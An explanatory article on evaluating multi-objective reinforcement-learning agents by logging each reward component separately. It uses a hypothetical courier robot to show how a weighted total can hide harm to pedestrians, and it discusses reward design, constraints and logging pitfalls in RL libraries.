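# Evaluating multi-objective reinforcement-learning agents by their separate reward components

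## Rewards with several components

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with tasks that have more than one aim, such as running a reservoir to generate electricity while avoiding floods. Designers commonly add the rewards for these aims into one number and train the program on it. Because that number can rise while the program fails at one of the aims, evaluators also record the reward for each aim separately throughout training. How to interpret these records depends on how the designer built the reward.

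### Agents, episodes and returns

The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions, and its *environment* is everything it acts upon. Suppose the agent steers a courier robot through a town centre. At each time step it receives a description of the current *state* (where the robot is, which parcels it carries, who is walking nearby) and chooses an *action*, such as driving forward or turning left. The environment responds with a new state and a *reward*, which is a number for that one step. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The usual mathematical model of this interaction is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*).

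An *episode* is one complete run of the task, which for the courier is one delivery round. In the standard software format, a "reset" function begins an episode and a "step" function moves it forward. *MO-Playground* (2026), a paper on simulators for robotics, traces this format to a toolbox now named Gymnasium. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many papers multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training algorithms often need this discount, but the plain sum is easier to interpret in evaluation because it counts things that happened.

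A *learning curve* plots a measure of performance, such as the return, against the amount of training, usually measured in time steps or episodes. If the reward has several components, an evaluator can draw a curve for each.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the agent saved at one point in training. Evaluators run it for several episodes with learning switched off, so that the results all come from one fixed policy.

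A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in one training run, such as the neural network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory actions. Running the same code with a different seed can produce a noticeably different policy. A result "across seeds" covers several independent runs.

### One number for each objective

An ordinary reward signal describes conduct poorly. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), which looks for counterparts of moral concepts in reinforcement learning, finds that under such a signal an action can be good in only one respect and bad in only one. A courier that drives over somebody's foot to deliver a parcel has done well in one respect and badly in another, and a single number cannot record both.

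*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a multi-objective Markov decision process by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a discount factor, a distribution over starting states and a reward function. Only the reward function differs from the single-objective case. It outputs a vector of $d$ numbers, one for each objective, where $d$ is at least 2. Each number is a *reward component*.

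Many simulated control tasks have rewards with several components. *AETDICE* (2026) uses simulated walking and swimming bodies with two rewards at every time step. These are forward speed and energy saving for some of the bodies, and running and jumping for a hopping one. Other systems combine the components into a single reward. In the driving system of *CRAFT* (2026), the reward for a simulated stretch of driving covers progress, adherence to the route, compliance with traffic rules and safety from collisions. To evaluate such an agent by its components, evaluators only need to record them before the program adds them up.

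The courier robot needs two components, and its rules are these:

- The delivery component $r_1$ is 1 for each parcel the robot delivers at that time step, and 0 if it delivers none.
- The pedestrian component $r_2$ is −1 for each pedestrian the robot bumps at that time step, and 0 if it bumps nobody. A contact sensor does the counting, and a contact that lasts several steps counts once.

The robot is hypothetical but plausible. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) tested a method for learning social norms on a delivery task in which norms conflict.

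Summing a component over the episode gives the *component return*,

$$G_j = \sum_t r_{j,t},$$

where $r_{j,t}$ is component $j$ at time step $t$. For the courier, $G_1$ is the number of parcels delivered and $G_2$ is minus the number of bumps. The *total reward* of the episode is the weighted sum

$$G = \sum_j w_j G_j,$$

in which the *weight* $w_j$ fixes how much one unit of component $j$ contributes. Hayes and colleagues let the weights sum to 1, while other writers set one weight to 1 and vary the rest. The choice makes no difference to which policy comes out best, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking alone. The courier's rules include no weights; they are a separate decision.

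*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a speed bump. The passenger is short of money, in no hurry and has a bad back, and so gives weights of 0.1 to speed, 0.5 to cost saving and 0.4 to comfort. Braking yields the reward vector (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1), with a weighted total of 1. Accelerating yields (5, −0.2, −1), with a weighted total of 0, so braking is the better choice under these weights.

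The same numbers illustrate a fact on which much of component-wise evaluation rests. Treat the two manoeuvres as two very short episodes. The average of their totals is 0.5. Now average each component first: 2.3 for speed, 0.1 for cost saving and 0.55 for comfort. Weighting these averages gives 0.23 + 0.05 + 0.22, which is again 0.5. This holds for any number of episodes $N$, because a weighted sum and an average are both sums and one can add up in either order:

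$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_j w_j G_j^{(n)} = \sum_j w_j \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_j^{(n)}\right).$$

Here $G_j^{(n)}$ is the return of component $j$ in episode $n$. An evaluator who has kept the average of every component can therefore calculate the average total for any weights without running the agent again. The components cannot be recovered from the total alone.

A rule that turns a reward vector into a single number is called a *utility function*. A weighted sum is one example, but a utility function can also be non-linear. Deschamps and colleagues imagine a delivery firm that must not neglect either of its two large clients, and score it by the smaller of the two clients' delivery counts, so extra deliveries to the better-served client do not raise the score. When the utility function is non-linear, the order of calculation matters. Scalarized expected returns (SER) are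 calculated by averaging over episodes and then applying the function, while expected scalarized returns (ESR) are calculated by applying the function to each episode and then averaging.

Without a utility function, many pairs of policies can't be ranked. For example, one courier policy may deliver more parcels while another bumps into fewer people. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If one policy on the front does better than another on one objective, it does worse on at least one other objective.

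### Turning an ethical requirement into a component

Most of these methods work the same way whatever the objectives are. An *ethical objective* represents a moral requirement, which someone has to express in numbers. Researchers usually do this in the reward function. In their survey of research on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning, Vishwanath and colleagues list 22 papers that changed the reward function for this purpose and eight that changed the policy function. Thirteen papers in the survey used multi-objective methods, and three used constrained or safe reinforcement learning.

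The simplest way to turn a requirement into a reward component is to penalize each *violation*, meaning each event that breaks the requirement. The courier's pedestrian component does this. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, add a bonus for praiseworthy acts. Their reward vector has three entries: an individual reward for the agent's own task, a normative reward that is zero or negative and punishes violations, and an evaluative reward that is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy acts. They keep the two ethical entries separate because an agent with a single ethical score could accumulate good deeds while ignoring some of its duties. They count a policy as ethical only if it reaches the highest possible value on both ethical entries, and as "ethical-optimal" if it also performs the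 agent's own task as well as any ethical policy can. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses the same division between duties and praiseworthy acts.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the example of a game about civility, in which an agent on its way to a destination finds garbage in its path. The agent's individual reward is 20 at the destination and −1 at every step elsewhere. Its ethical rewards are −10 for throwing the garbage at another agent and 10 for pushing it into a bin. They gave the individual reward a weight of 1 and both ethical rewards a common weight, and calculated that three policies are each best for some value of the common weight.

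| Policy | Individual value | Normative value | Evaluative value | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Regimented: obeys the norm, ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Ethical: takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The reward for the bin is 10 but contributes only 2.4, presumably because the calculation discounts later rewards. At an ethical weight of 0.5, the three totals are −0.33, 2.27 and 1.79, so an agent that maximises the total will leave the other agent alone and leave the bin empty. The moral requirement is the same at a weight of 0.5 as at 0.71, but the best policy is different because the designer changed a multiplier.

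Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also prove that a sufficient ethical weight always exists if the process is finite and at least one ethical policy is possible. For each unethical policy, some weight is large enough to make it score worse than an ethical one, and the largest of these weights works for all of them. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, a follow-up by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, extends the approach to several moral values at once. The guarantee applies to optimal policies. A standard learning algorithm did find the ethical policy in the civility game, but training on a larger task may stop well short of the optimum, and then only measurement can establish what the agent does.

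A designer can also avoid weights and impose a limit. In a *constrained* Markov decision process the violations go into a separate cost $c$, and the agent maximises its expected return subject to a ceiling $d$ on the expected sum of costs:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

When there are several costs, each has its own ceiling. For the courier, $c$ would be $-r_2$, the number of bumps. Ceilings are attractive because they have a meaning outside the algorithm. *Human-Centric Active Perception for Autonomous Observation* (2020) specifies four scenarios both as weights and as ceilings. Moving from the first scenario to the second lowers one ceiling, from 180 to 40, but requires changing three of the four weights. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) goes further and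 uses costs that are 1 whenever a given behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. After normalisation, the ceiling is the highest rate of the behaviour that the designer will accept, which people can discuss without knowing about reward scales.

A limit on expected cost is still a weak guarantee. Designers usually set the limit above zero, and *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the constrained form therefore often permits some positive average cost, which is unsuitable when a requirement must hold in every state. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tightens the constraint by bounding the expected future cost after every history the agent can reach, so that low cost early in an episode cannot offset high cost later. This is still a bound on an expectation, so a single episode can exceed it.

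Whichever form the designer picks, the component may measure the requirement poorly. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, notes that the usual method attaches punishments to particular state-action pairs, and that researchers have said little about how to choose the punishments or where to put them. Neufeld instead writes the norms in a formal logic of obligations and uses a theorem prover during training to determine whether to punish the agent. This makes the translation from norms to punishments explicit and open to inspection, but it cannot address harms that the norms or the state description leave out.

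In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that compressing different moral considerations into a single reward obscures trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit the proxy. They recommend a separate component for each moral value. Separate components avoid the compression, but each is still a proxy. The courier's contact sensor may miss a light touch. It registers nothing when a cyclist swerves to avoid the robot and falls, and it may well register a bump when a distracted pedestrian walks into the stationary robot. A pedestrian return of zero therefore means only that the sensor counted no bumps in that episode, and someone may still have been harmed.

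## How a total reward hides a failed objective

Suppose the courier's designer gives the delivery component a weight of 1 and the pedestrian component a weight of 2, so that each bump cancels two deliveries. A robot that delivers $P$ parcels and bumps $B$ people in a round then has a total reward of $P - 2B$. Compare three such robots:

| Courier | Parcels | Bumps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
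| A | 20 | 0 | 20 − 0 = 20 |
| B | 30 | 5 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| C | 36 | 8 | 36 − 16 = 20 |

On a plot of total reward the three robots are level, although A touches nobody and C runs into eight people on every round.

### Outcomes that share a total

Every pair of numbers that satisfies

$$P = 20 + 2B$$

gives a total of 20. On a graph with bumps on the horizontal axis and parcels on the vertical one, these pairs lie on a straight line. A robot can move up that line, adding two parcels and one bump at a time, and its total will not change. With three components, the outcomes that share a total form a plane. With $d$ components they form a *hyperplane*, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it. An evaluator who knows only the total has one equation for $d$ unknowns. For a driving reward with four parts, like the one in *CRAFT*, that leaves three of them free.

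The total does set some limits. If the robot carries at most 40 parcels, a total of 20 means that it bumped no more than ten people, because even 40 deliveries cannot pay for an eleventh bump. In general,

$$B \le \frac{P_{\max} - G}{w},$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the largest possible number of deliveries, $G$ the total and $w$ the weight of the pedestrian component. At a weight of 2, a total of 40 rules out any bump and a total of 30 allows up to five. So the total is good evidence of harmlessness only near its ceiling, and agents on difficult tasks seldom get near it.

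Learning curves have the same defect. Here are two training runs, each with six checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Run 1: parcels | Run 1: bumps | Run 2: parcels | Run 2: bumps | Total in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 3 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | 26 | 4 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 6 | 30 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In run 1 the robot learns to hurry. From one checkpoint to the next it gains four parcels and one bump, which raises the total by 4 − 2 = 2. In run 2 it gains two parcels and bumps nobody, which also raises the total by 2. An evaluator who plots only the total sees the same rising line for both runs and would reasonably report that both robots are learning well.

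### Scale, rarity and bonuses

At least a bump takes a noticeable amount off the courier's total. Suppose instead that the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for every metre of progress towards an address, and that a round covers about 3,000 metres. At a weight of 2, five bumps take 10 off a total of about 3,000, which is a third of one per cent. The weight is also too small for training, since three extra metres of progress outweigh the penalty for a bump. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a warning from earlier work that the relative scale of the rewards in a weighted sum heavily influences what an agent learns.

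A weight therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the units of its component. In the civility game, with ethical rewards of 10 and −10, the ethical policy became optimal at a weight of 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, reduced the ethical rewards to 1 and −1, and the threshold rose to 7. They seem to have mixed up the two scales, because their passage on training gives the weight as 0.71, presumably left over from the earlier version. According to their table, an agent with the smaller rewards and a weight of 0.71 gets the highest total reward by throwing the garbage at its neighbour.

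Rare violations are hard to detect in a total reward even when the weight is sensible. If a courier bumps somebody once in 50 rounds, a weight of 2 lowers its average total by 0.04. If deliveries per round have a standard deviation of 4 parcels, the average over 100 independent rounds has a standard error of 0.4, ten times the effect of the bumps. Reducing the standard error to 0.04 would take 10,000 rounds. An evaluator who counts bumps has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one in the first 100 rounds.

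*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) recommends reporting a separate count of violations for each safety constraint, alongside the total. Its constraints for a simulated humanoid include limits on joint angles and footfall force, and a requirement to avoid moving obstacles. If an evaluator looks only at the total, a humanoid that exceeds its joint-angle limits less often but hits more obstacles can appear to have become safer.

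Positive terms can cancel penalties. Designers often add *shaping* rewards, small rewards for intermediate progress that help an agent learn when the main reward is infrequent. If the courier earns 0.05 points for each time step that brings it closer to an address, 400 such steps earn it 20 points, enough to cancel the penalties for ten bumps. And if it loses nothing for moving away again, it can keep collecting the shaping reward by driving back and forth.

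One precaution is to cap the bonus. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for search agents, which retrieve documents to answer questions. The agent receives a score between 0 and 1 for its answer, plus a bonus of at most 0.25 for progress in retrieval, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. The bonus can still reverse the ranking when the answers' scores are closer. An answer that scores 0.6 and earns the whole bonus reaches 0.85 and beats an answer that scores 0.8 without a bonus. Before choosing 0.25, the researchers tried several bonus sizes on saved attempts (3,840 in the main sample) and measured how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two attempts at the same question.

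Cancellation can also happen inside the ethical component. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add their penalties and bonuses together before applying the ethical weight. If the courier robot gets a bonus of 1 each time it stops to let somebody cross, a robot that gives way five times and bumps five people has an ethical return of 0, the same as a robot that meets nobody all day. To detect the bumps, an evaluator also has to record the penalties and bonuses separately.

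### When the weights are right

A defender of the total can argue that nothing has gone wrong in these examples. If the firm thinks one bump is as bad as two undelivered parcels, then couriers A, B and C are equally good and their totals should be equal. If the firm finds courier C unacceptable, it has set the weight too low and should raise it. Once the weight reflects the firm's priorities, a higher total is by definition a better outcome, and looking at the components only encourages people to second-guess a decision they have already made.

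The theorem of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, that a large enough ethical weight makes every optimal policy ethical, gives this objection mathematical support. Let $V_0(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the agent's own task and $V_e(\pi)$ its expected ethical return, penalties and bonuses together, so that an agent with ethical weight $w$ maximises

$$V_0(\pi) + w\,V_e(\pi).$$

The proof is short. Let $\pi^*$ be the ethical policy that is best at the agent's own task, and let $\rho$ be any unethical policy. Then $\pi^*$ has the higher total whenever

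$$w > \frac{V_0(\rho) - V_0(\pi^*)}{V_e(\pi^*) - V_e(\rho)}.$$

The numerator is what the agent gains on its own task by being unethical, and the denominator is the ethical return it loses. The denominator is always positive, because $\pi^*$ has the highest possible ethical return and $\rho$ does not. The proof needs to consider only deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. A finite process has a finite number of these, so one of the ratios is the largest, and any weight above it is enough. The ethical policies all have the same ethical return, so the agent chooses between them by their return on its own task.

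The ratio is (30 − 20)/5 = 2 for couriers A and B, and (36 − 20)/8 = 2 for A and C. At a weight of 2.5, the totals for A, B and C are 20, 17.5 and 16, so courier A, which incurs no penalty, has the highest total.

The theorem's proof takes the ethical rewards as given, so it covers only harms that those rewards record. It also assumes that an ethical policy exists, which in the 2022 version means one that never incurs a penalty. If distracted pedestrians occasionally walk into the courier wherever it goes outside the depot, and the contact sensor counts these collisions as bumps, then the only ethical policy is to stay in the depot. A large enough weight will keep the courier there.

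Finding the right weight is also hard. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute all the policies that are best for some ethical weight, take the two with the highest ethical returns, and solve for the weight at which their total rewards are equal. This works for a small grid of cells, but nobody can do it exactly for a robot with a camera and a neural network, so the designer has to guess a weight or try several.

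The most important assumption for evaluation is that the agent finds an optimal policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues stated this condition explicitly in 2022, but training on larger tasks may not meet it. With a weight of 3, which is well above the threshold, the clean courier delivers 20 parcels for a total of 20. If training stops at a total of 19, the robot may have made 19 clean deliveries, or it may have made 22 and bumped somebody, since 22 − 3 is also 19. Even with the right weight, the firm can't tell from the total whether its robot hits people.

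Such near-ties are likely because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight that works, to interfere as little as possible with the agent's original task. In the version of the game that accompanies the proof, their chosen weight of 0.71 gives the ethical policy a total of 0.59 + 0.71 × 2.4 = 2.294 and the runner-up a total of 1.43 + 0.71 × 1.2 = 2.282. The totals differ by about half a per cent, but the runner-up has only half the ethical return.

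With a much larger weight, the total for a single round shows both how many parcels the robot delivered and how many people it bumped, but an average over many rounds may not. If a round has at most 40 parcels and the weight is 100, a total of 19 can only mean 19 deliveries and no bumps, and −81 can only mean 19 deliveries and one bump. But evaluators report averages. Over 100 rounds, a robot that averages 20 parcels and bumps one person in all has an average total of 20 − 1 = 19, the same as a robot that averages 19 parcels and bumps nobody. Heavy penalties can also spoil the training. An untrained robot that often bumps into people gets a higher total by staying in the depot, which scores 0, than by going out and losing 100 points at the first collision, so it may never practise enough to learn to avoid people.

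### Whether one number is enough

Reinforcement-learning researchers have also debated whether scalar rewards, which are single numbers, can account for intelligence in general. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence, including perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. It became good at openings and endgames without a separate reward for either. Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar and note that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions do not usually generalise.

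This proposal differs from the older *reward hypothesis*, which *Reward 2022* (2022), a set of lecture slides, quotes from Sutton and Littman: all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. That hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, whereas Silver and colleagues are concerned with the abilities an agent acquires while pursuing a goal. They suggest that very different rewards might produce much the same abilities. If they are right, a courier could develop excellent eyesight and planning under a reward that undervalues pedestrians, but their proposal offers no assurance about how the courier would treat pedestrians.

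Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a scalar reward may suffice for some abilities, such as imitation. Their main technical objection is that no choice of weights will make a weighted sum select certain outcomes. Courier D, which delivers 26 parcels and bumps four people, would be one such outcome. D beats A only if the weight $w$ is below 1.5, because 26 − 4$w$ must exceed 20. It beats C, which delivers 36 parcels and bumps eight people, only if $w$ is above 2.5. No weight satisfies both conditions, so training on a weighted sum of these components would never favour D over both A and C. Yet neither A nor C dominates D, and a firm that will tolerate at most four bumps would choose D over either.

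Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no scalar can represent a *lexicographic* ordering, in which one objective has absolute priority and the others only break ties. In their theorem, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues can still give ethics priority with a large weight because they assume a finite process. Finitely many deterministic policies have a smallest nonzero ethical difference, and a large enough weight can make even that difference decisive. If ethical returns can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, every weight is too small for some pair of outcomes.

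The example of courier D is an argument against weighted sums, but not against every scalar reward. The designer could give a single reward at the end of the round, equal to the number of parcels if there were at most four bumps and zero otherwise. Courier D would then score 26, A would score 20 and C would score 0. A scalar reward can reproduce any utility function that applies to each episode separately (ESR), provided that the agent can keep track of its component returns. It cannot in general reproduce a non-linear function of the averages over many episodes (SER), because no single round determines those averages. Silver and colleagues' argument can therefore cover more objectives than weighted sums can express. For an evaluator, however, the end-of-round reward is even less informative, because a score of 26 could now mean anywhere from zero to four bumps.

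Most of this dispute is about training. Vamplew and colleagues argue, for instance, that an agent with a vector reward can learn about objectives that do not matter yet and adapt quickly when priorities change. Silver and colleagues had already argued that a general method for maximising one reward would cover such special cases. Someone who fully agrees with Silver and colleagues on this could still want to see the components after training, just as a company that aims only at profit keeps separate accounts of income and costs.

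Dulac-Arnold and colleagues assume that the training reward is a weighted sum, and ask evaluators to report each component's return so that the people responsible for a system can see which trade-offs its policy makes. They also observe that many researchers train on discounted returns and evaluate on undiscounted ones, so it is already normal to use different measures for training and evaluation.

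Vamplew and colleagues argue that when a system with a single objective does harm, it can report only what state it perceived and that its action maximised the reward. A system with several objectives can also report how it traded one against another. Component returns show the outcome of that trade-off, but showing what the agent would have done under different weights requires other policies for comparison. Vamplew and colleagues therefore propose that an agent learn a set of policies, one for each way of valuing the objectives, so that people can review the results of the policy in use and switch to another.

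Such reviews matter because the weights are often provisional. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that system owners often don't know clearly what they want to optimise, and that training on one measure tends to reveal others they also care about. The courier firm may have agreed to a weight of 2 before it had a robot. When it learns that courier B delivers ten more parcels than courier A but hits five people, it may decide that 2 was far too low. It would have had no reason to reconsider if it had been told only that both robots scored 20.

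## Recording each component during training and evaluation

The courier firm can find out that courier B hits five people on every round only if its software stores the number of bumps before combining it with the number of deliveries. This takes a few lines of code, but it is harder to decide what to store and to notice when another part of the program has already altered the numbers.

### From the reward vector to a point on a curve

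The courier's reward vector is (1, 0) at a time step when it delivers a parcel and touches nobody, and (0, −1) when it bumps one pedestrian and delivers nothing. The evaluator keeps a running sum, or *accumulator*, for each component and adds the new vector at each step. At the end of the episode the accumulators hold the component returns. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, write them as one vector for a policy $\pi$:

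$$\boldsymbol{J}^{multi}(\pi) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{T} r_j(s_i, a_i)\Big)_{1 \le j \le K}$$

$T$ is the number of steps in the episode, $K$ is the number of components, and $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the state and action at step $i$. The formula contains no weights and no discount factor. For courier B it gives (30, −5). Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed the formula partly because plots of the Pareto front don't scale well beyond two or three objectives, whereas each new objective adds only one number to this vector.

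One episode is a small sample, so the evaluator averages over several. In pseudocode, the procedure for the courier is:

```
starts = fixed list of starting situations
for each checkpoint:
    records = empty list
    for each start in starts:
        state = environment.reset(start)
        G = [0, 0]                    # parcels, minus bumps
        total = 0
        done = false
        while not done:
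            action = policy(state)    # learning and exploration off
            state, r, reward, done = environment.step(action)
            G = G + r                 # raw components
            total = total + reward    # the number used in training
        add a copy of (G, total) to records
    plot the mean of G over records, one curve per component
```

Suppose the five evaluation rounds at one checkpoint yield 22, 18, 20, 25 and 15 parcels, and 0, 1, 0, 2 and 0 bumps. The checkpoint's value is 20 on the delivery curve and −0.6 on the pedestrian curve. With a weight of 2 on the pedestrian component, the average total is 18.8.

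Evaluation uses the same list of starting situations at every checkpoint, so that a curve does not dip merely because one checkpoint started on market day. The evaluation program also needs to copy the accumulated rewards before the environment resets. In MOMAland, a library for tasks with several agents and several objectives, the recorder passes on the accumulator itself at the end of an episode, and the next reset sets its entries to zero.

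### Choices that change the curve

An evaluator can plot the raw component $r_j$ or the weighted component $w_j r_j$. Raw components stay in familiar units, such as parcels and bumps, and can be multiplied by the weights later. Weighted curves become misleading when designers change the weights during training. If the weight on bumps rises from 0.5 to 2 while the robot keeps bumping three people a round, the weighted curve falls from −1.5 to −6, as if the robot were getting worse.

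Dulac-Arnold and colleagues needed raw components for a similar reason. They trained two algorithms on four simulated control tasks with the reward

$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\, r_b + \alpha\, r_c,$$

where $r_b$ is the reward for the task and $r_c$ is the number of safety constraints that the agent satisfies at that step. They then varied $\alpha$. A total at $\alpha = 0.2$ and a total at $\alpha = 0.8$ are in different units, so comparing them would tell nobody anything. The separate plots of $r_b$ and $r_c$ did show the trade-off: the agents soon took the constraints into account as $\alpha$ rose, but too much emphasis on them quickly damaged performance on the task.

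Weighted components are still worth calculating to check the reward design. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training language models on one or a few GPUs, advises designers to look at how much each term actually contributes, because a term with a large variance can dominate a sum even at a small weight. Suppose the courier's reward also includes metres of progress at a weight of 0.1, and progress varies between rounds with a standard deviation of 200 metres. That term typically moves the total by 20 points, while five bumps move it by 10.

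With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a bump at step 300 has a weight of $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05, so a robot could improve its discounted pedestrian return by hitting people later in the round. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) say in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that when the task itself has no discount, a discount used for training is a setting inside the algorithm, and the reported measure should be the undiscounted return. They do report discounted returns for a maze in which the only reward is 1 at the goal, where the discount is part of the problem and the discounted return measures how quickly the agent arrived. It is hard to think of a similar justification for discounting bumps.

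Component returns also depend on episode length. A 100-step round with one bump has the same pedestrian return as a 900-step round with one bump, although the robot hit people nine times as often in the short round. Dividing by the number of steps gives a rate, which can be combined across rounds in two ways. Averaging the rates of the two rounds gives (10 + 1.1)/2, or about 5.6 bumps per 1,000 steps. Dividing total bumps by total steps gives 2 per 1,000, which is the better estimate of how many people the robot will hit in a day's driving.

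During training, an agent takes some actions at random to explore. If the courier moves at random on 5 per cent of its steps, and one random move in 25 leads to a bump, exploration alone causes two bumps in a round of 1,000 steps. The training curve will then level off at about −2 even if the learned policy never touches anybody. Evaluation with exploration off removes this effect. But if the robot is learning on real streets, only the training record shows the people it hit while learning. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues generally evaluate the same policy that they train, because they regard a real system as having no separate evaluation phase. They report averages over the last 100 training episodes.

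Turning exploration off can change how a stochastic policy behaves. A robot that waits at a crossing 40 per cent of the time and otherwise drives on will never wait there if the evaluator makes it always take its most probable action. Evaluators should therefore state whether they sampled actions or took the most probable ones.

Patterson and colleagues explain why putting episodes on the horizontal axis can make an agent seem to learn faster than it does. One agent might spend 9,999 steps exploring a maze in its first episode, while another reaches the goal by chance after 100. By the second episode, the first agent may have a nearly optimal policy and seem to have learned much faster, but it has had about a hundred times as much experience. The difference might be small if performance were plotted against environment steps. When they plot training episodes against steps, they assign each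 step the return of its episode, which produces a staircase-shaped curve. With separate evaluation, a checkpoint's horizontal position is the number of training steps before it, excluding evaluation steps.

### Software that keeps the vector

Gymnasium's step function returns a single reward. *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Alegre et al.) introduced MO-Gymnasium, a variant whose step function returns a vector of rewards. MO-Gymnasium includes more than 20 environments. Much of the rest of it consists of *wrappers*, layers of code around an environment that record or change what passes through them.

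The recording wrapper does the same job as the accumulators in the pseudocode. According to MO-Gymnasium's *Vector Wrappers* documentation, it records the component returns, the discounted component returns, the number of steps and the elapsed time for each finished episode. The discount factor is 1 by default, so both sets of returns are the same unless the user changes it. MO-Gymnasium's *Release Notes* (2024) list an October 2024 fix for an off-by-one error in the discounted returns, which is a reason to note the software version next to any older discounted results.

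MORL-Baselines, the companion library by Felten and colleagues, contains more than ten learning algorithms and tools to evaluate them. One function in MORL-Baselines' *Evaluations* runs a single episode and returns the total and the component vector, each with and without discounting. The evaluator has to call it for every starting situation and save the vector. For algorithms that learn one policy, the draft test plan in MORL-Baselines' *Performance assessments* uses only the total, or its discounted version, as the measure of performance. An evaluator who saves only that measure will lose the components, even though the software calculated them.

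The tools can't make up for an unsuitable set of components. In the lunar-lander task of Felten and colleagues, one component is 100 for a successful landing and −100 for a crash. An average of 0 could come from a craft that lands half the time and crashes the other half, or from one that hovers without landing. Their water-reservoir task defines four components but by default uses only two, upstream flooding and the shortfall in water supply, so a default run leaves no record of downstream flooding or the shortfall in electricity.

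A component's meaning can also change between versions of a task. According to MO-Gymnasium's *mo halfcheetah*, version 5 of this simulated running task scales the movement penalty differently from version 4. Curves from the two versions shouldn't appear on the same axes without a conversion.

### Faults in the record

The order of the wrappers matters because a recorder can only add up the rewards that reach it. MO-Gymnasium's *Wrappers* include one that replaces the reward vector with its weighted sum, one that normalises a chosen component and one that clips a component to a fixed range. A recorder placed outside the weighted-sum wrapper receives only the total. If it is placed outside the clipping wrapper and the lower limit is −1, it records only one collision when a courier runs into three people in the same step.

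Normalisation is harder to spot because its effect changes over time. Gymnasium has a wrapper that keeps rescaling rewards so that their moving average has a roughly constant variance. Suppose such a wrapper divides the pedestrian component by 2 early in training and by 0.5 later. An early round with four bumps and a later round with one bump will both be recorded as −2, so the curve will stay flat even though the robot has improved. Placing the recorder next to the environment, inside every wrapper that changes rewards, prevents both faults.

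Training and evaluation rewards can also be recorded on different scales. Developers of Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of learning algorithms, discussed such a case in 2020, in a thread that Lightrun reposted. The library's evaluation function reported rewards after preprocessing, while the training log showed them before it. One developer warned that adding another recorder outside the existing wrappers would not help if an inner wrapper had already clipped the rewards.

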